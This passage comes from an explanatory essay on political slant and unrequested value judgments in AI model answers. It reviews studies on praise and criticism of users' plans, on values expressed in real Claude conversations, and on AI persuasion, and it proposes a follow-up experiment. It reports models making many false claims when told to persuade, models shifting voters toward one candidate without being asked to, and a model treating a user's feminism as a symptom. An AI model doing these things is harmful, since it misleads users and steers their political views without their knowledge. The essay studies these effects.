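There is therefore no single figure for the slant in accurate answers. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that American readers of both parties perceive a left lean in many models' short answers to contested questions, and that the size of this perceived lean varies greatly between companies. Google's results suggest that a developer can remove most of the open one-sidedness. These tests were not designed to measure how much slant would then remain in the choice of facts.

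### Praise and criticism that nobody requested

Users often tell an assistant what they plan to do without asking whether they should. If it answers "That's great!", it has judged the plan before giving any facts. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, measured how often this happens. In one informal example, GPT-4o replied "That's great!" to a user who was thinking of campaigning for Joe Biden. When the candidate was Donald Trump, it called campaigning "a significant decision" that can be rewarding and challenging.

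In the main experiments, Peterson tested six models from 2024 and graded each reply as praise, criticism or neither. When users announced plans to support or oppose a news outlet, most models praised or criticised them more than 70 percent of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 88 percent of cases, and Claude 3 Sonnet in 35 percent.

Most of the models' apparent preference for left-leaning outlets disappeared when Peterson took into account the outlets' reliability ratings, which tend to be low at both political extremes. Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 still showed some preference for the left. A model that discourages a user from relying on an unreliable outlet is making an epistemic value judgment, which an assistant can hardly avoid. That judgment depends on somebody's rating of reliability, which people who trust the outlet are unlikely to accept.

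One weakness of the experiment is that many of the users' statements were melodramatic, such as a plan to give an uncle the silent treatment because he opposes a particular outlet. A model that criticises this plan may be objecting to the treatment of the uncle rather than to the user's view of the outlet. Peterson reversed each statement to balance such effects, which makes the comparison between outlets fairer but doesn't correct the overall rate of criticism.

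A second experiment covered everyday moral choices, such as helping coworkers or harming animals. Claude 3 Sonnet was no longer reticent, and praised or criticised 64 percent of the plans, about as often as the other models. All six models largely agreed with human ratings of the same actions. Peterson describes a tradeoff between reticence and alignment, because a model that never judges its users can't discourage them from doing harm.

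Topics on the border between politics and morality caused problems. When a user wrote "I'm overwhelmed and I'm just gonna be a feminist", Claude said it had no strong opinion on feminism, but then treated it as a symptom by suggesting self-care, counselling and other healthy ways of coping.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Values in the Wild* looked for value judgments in real conversations with Claude. The researchers took 700,000 conversations from a single week and kept the roughly 308,000 that called for more than a factual reply. A language model then listed the values that Claude's answers expressed, and found 3,307 different ones. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism, each in about 23 percent of the conversations. Others depended on the subject. Claude tended to stress "healthy boundaries" when people asked about relationships and "historical accuracy" when they asked about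 controversial events.

That total overstates the problem for fact-value separation, because the researchers counted anything that seemed to guide an answer. A clearly organised explanation of photosynthesis could count as expressing the value of clarity without judging anything. The phrase "healthy boundaries" is a better example of the problem, because "healthy" is a thick word and some families think a good daughter has few boundaries with her mother.

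The researchers also recorded how Claude responded to values users expressed. It strongly supported them in about 28 percent of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 percent. In about 7 percent it reframed them, acknowledging them and adding another perspective. Much of this support may be harmless, such as sharing a user's wish to write well. But it means that two users with different values can get the same facts with different evaluations, and neither will see the other's answer.

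### What changes readers' minds

Experiments on persuasion suggest that facts persuade people more than moral appeals do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a political position. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

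The researchers gave the models eight strategies. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, 27 percent more and the largest shift of the eight. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own moral values, moved opinion less than simply telling the model to persuade.

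Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade better. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of opinion change. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, but there were so few strategies that the data are consistent with anything from 0.05 to 0.99. The strategies also differed in ways other than the number of claims.

Many of the claims were false. The team checked 466,769 of them with the help of a language model and professional fact-checkers, and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model told to produce evidence seems to keep making claims after it runs out of good evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how persuasive the same models would have been with only true claims.

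A later study comes closer to isolating the effect of the amount of information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The models won by 4.6 points. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. After practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

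The researchers then limited the AI to replies of human length, written at human speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the advantage came from how much the AI could say in the time, not from better rhetoric. But the restriction changed length and speed together, and longer replies also contain more reasoning and reassurance, so facts may not explain the whole advantage.

This complicates the case for fact-value separation, because the evidence it leaves in an answer seems to persuade people most. A slanted selection of facts could keep much of its persuasive effect even after an editor cut every value judgment.

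A single answer is somewhat less persuasive than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. That was a 41 percent increase, so the message alone must have moved opinion by about 7 points. A month after the conversations, between 36 and 42 percent of the original change remained.

All of these models were set up to persuade, and each conversation was about a single political issue. But most people probably don't discuss any one economic policy with a chatbot very often, so months of ordinary use of an assistant with a mild, unintended slant may expose them to only a few slanted sentences about it. Someone who asks an assistant ten questions about a referendum the night before the vote is closer to the participants in these experiments, even though the assistant isn't set up to persuade her.

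Models can also shift opinion without being told to. In *Hidden Persuaders*, a 2024 study led by Yujin Potter, 935 registered American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three models. The researchers had not asked the models to support either man. Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points over five exchanges. The models were free to praise and criticise, though, so this result combines the effects of their facts and their value judgments.

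### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have directly tested how answers that state only true facts and give no verdicts affect readers' political opinions. The persuasion experiments allowed false claims and gave the models a side to argue for. JANUS annotators judged whether summaries were misleading, but nobody measured whether the summaries changed a decision. The tests of political slant scored answers but did not record what readers believed afterwards.

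Researchers could directly test how slant in accurate answers affects readers by taking a question, such as whether a city should adopt rent control, and writing three answers from the same pool of checked facts. The first would give equal weight to the evidence on both sides, the second would include only facts that favour one side, and the third would add a verdict to the second. People would state their opinion before and after reading one of the answers, and say how neutral it seemed.

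The gap between the second and third groups would show how much a verdict influences readers when the facts already point one way. If the gap were small, leaving out the verdict would do little to protect readers from a slanted answer. It might even do harm if people in the second group called their answer neutral while those in the third recognised theirs as advocacy. The comparison with the balanced answer would show how much the selection of facts influences readers.

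Hall and his colleagues planned a related study on questions where the facts are clear. Hall told Harrison that readers may perceive bias in an assistant that simply adopts the tone of "I'll just tell you facts". If he is right, the simplest form of fact-value separation, stating only the facts, could seem biased to readers even when the facts are chosen fairly, because the tone would sound like a claim to authority.
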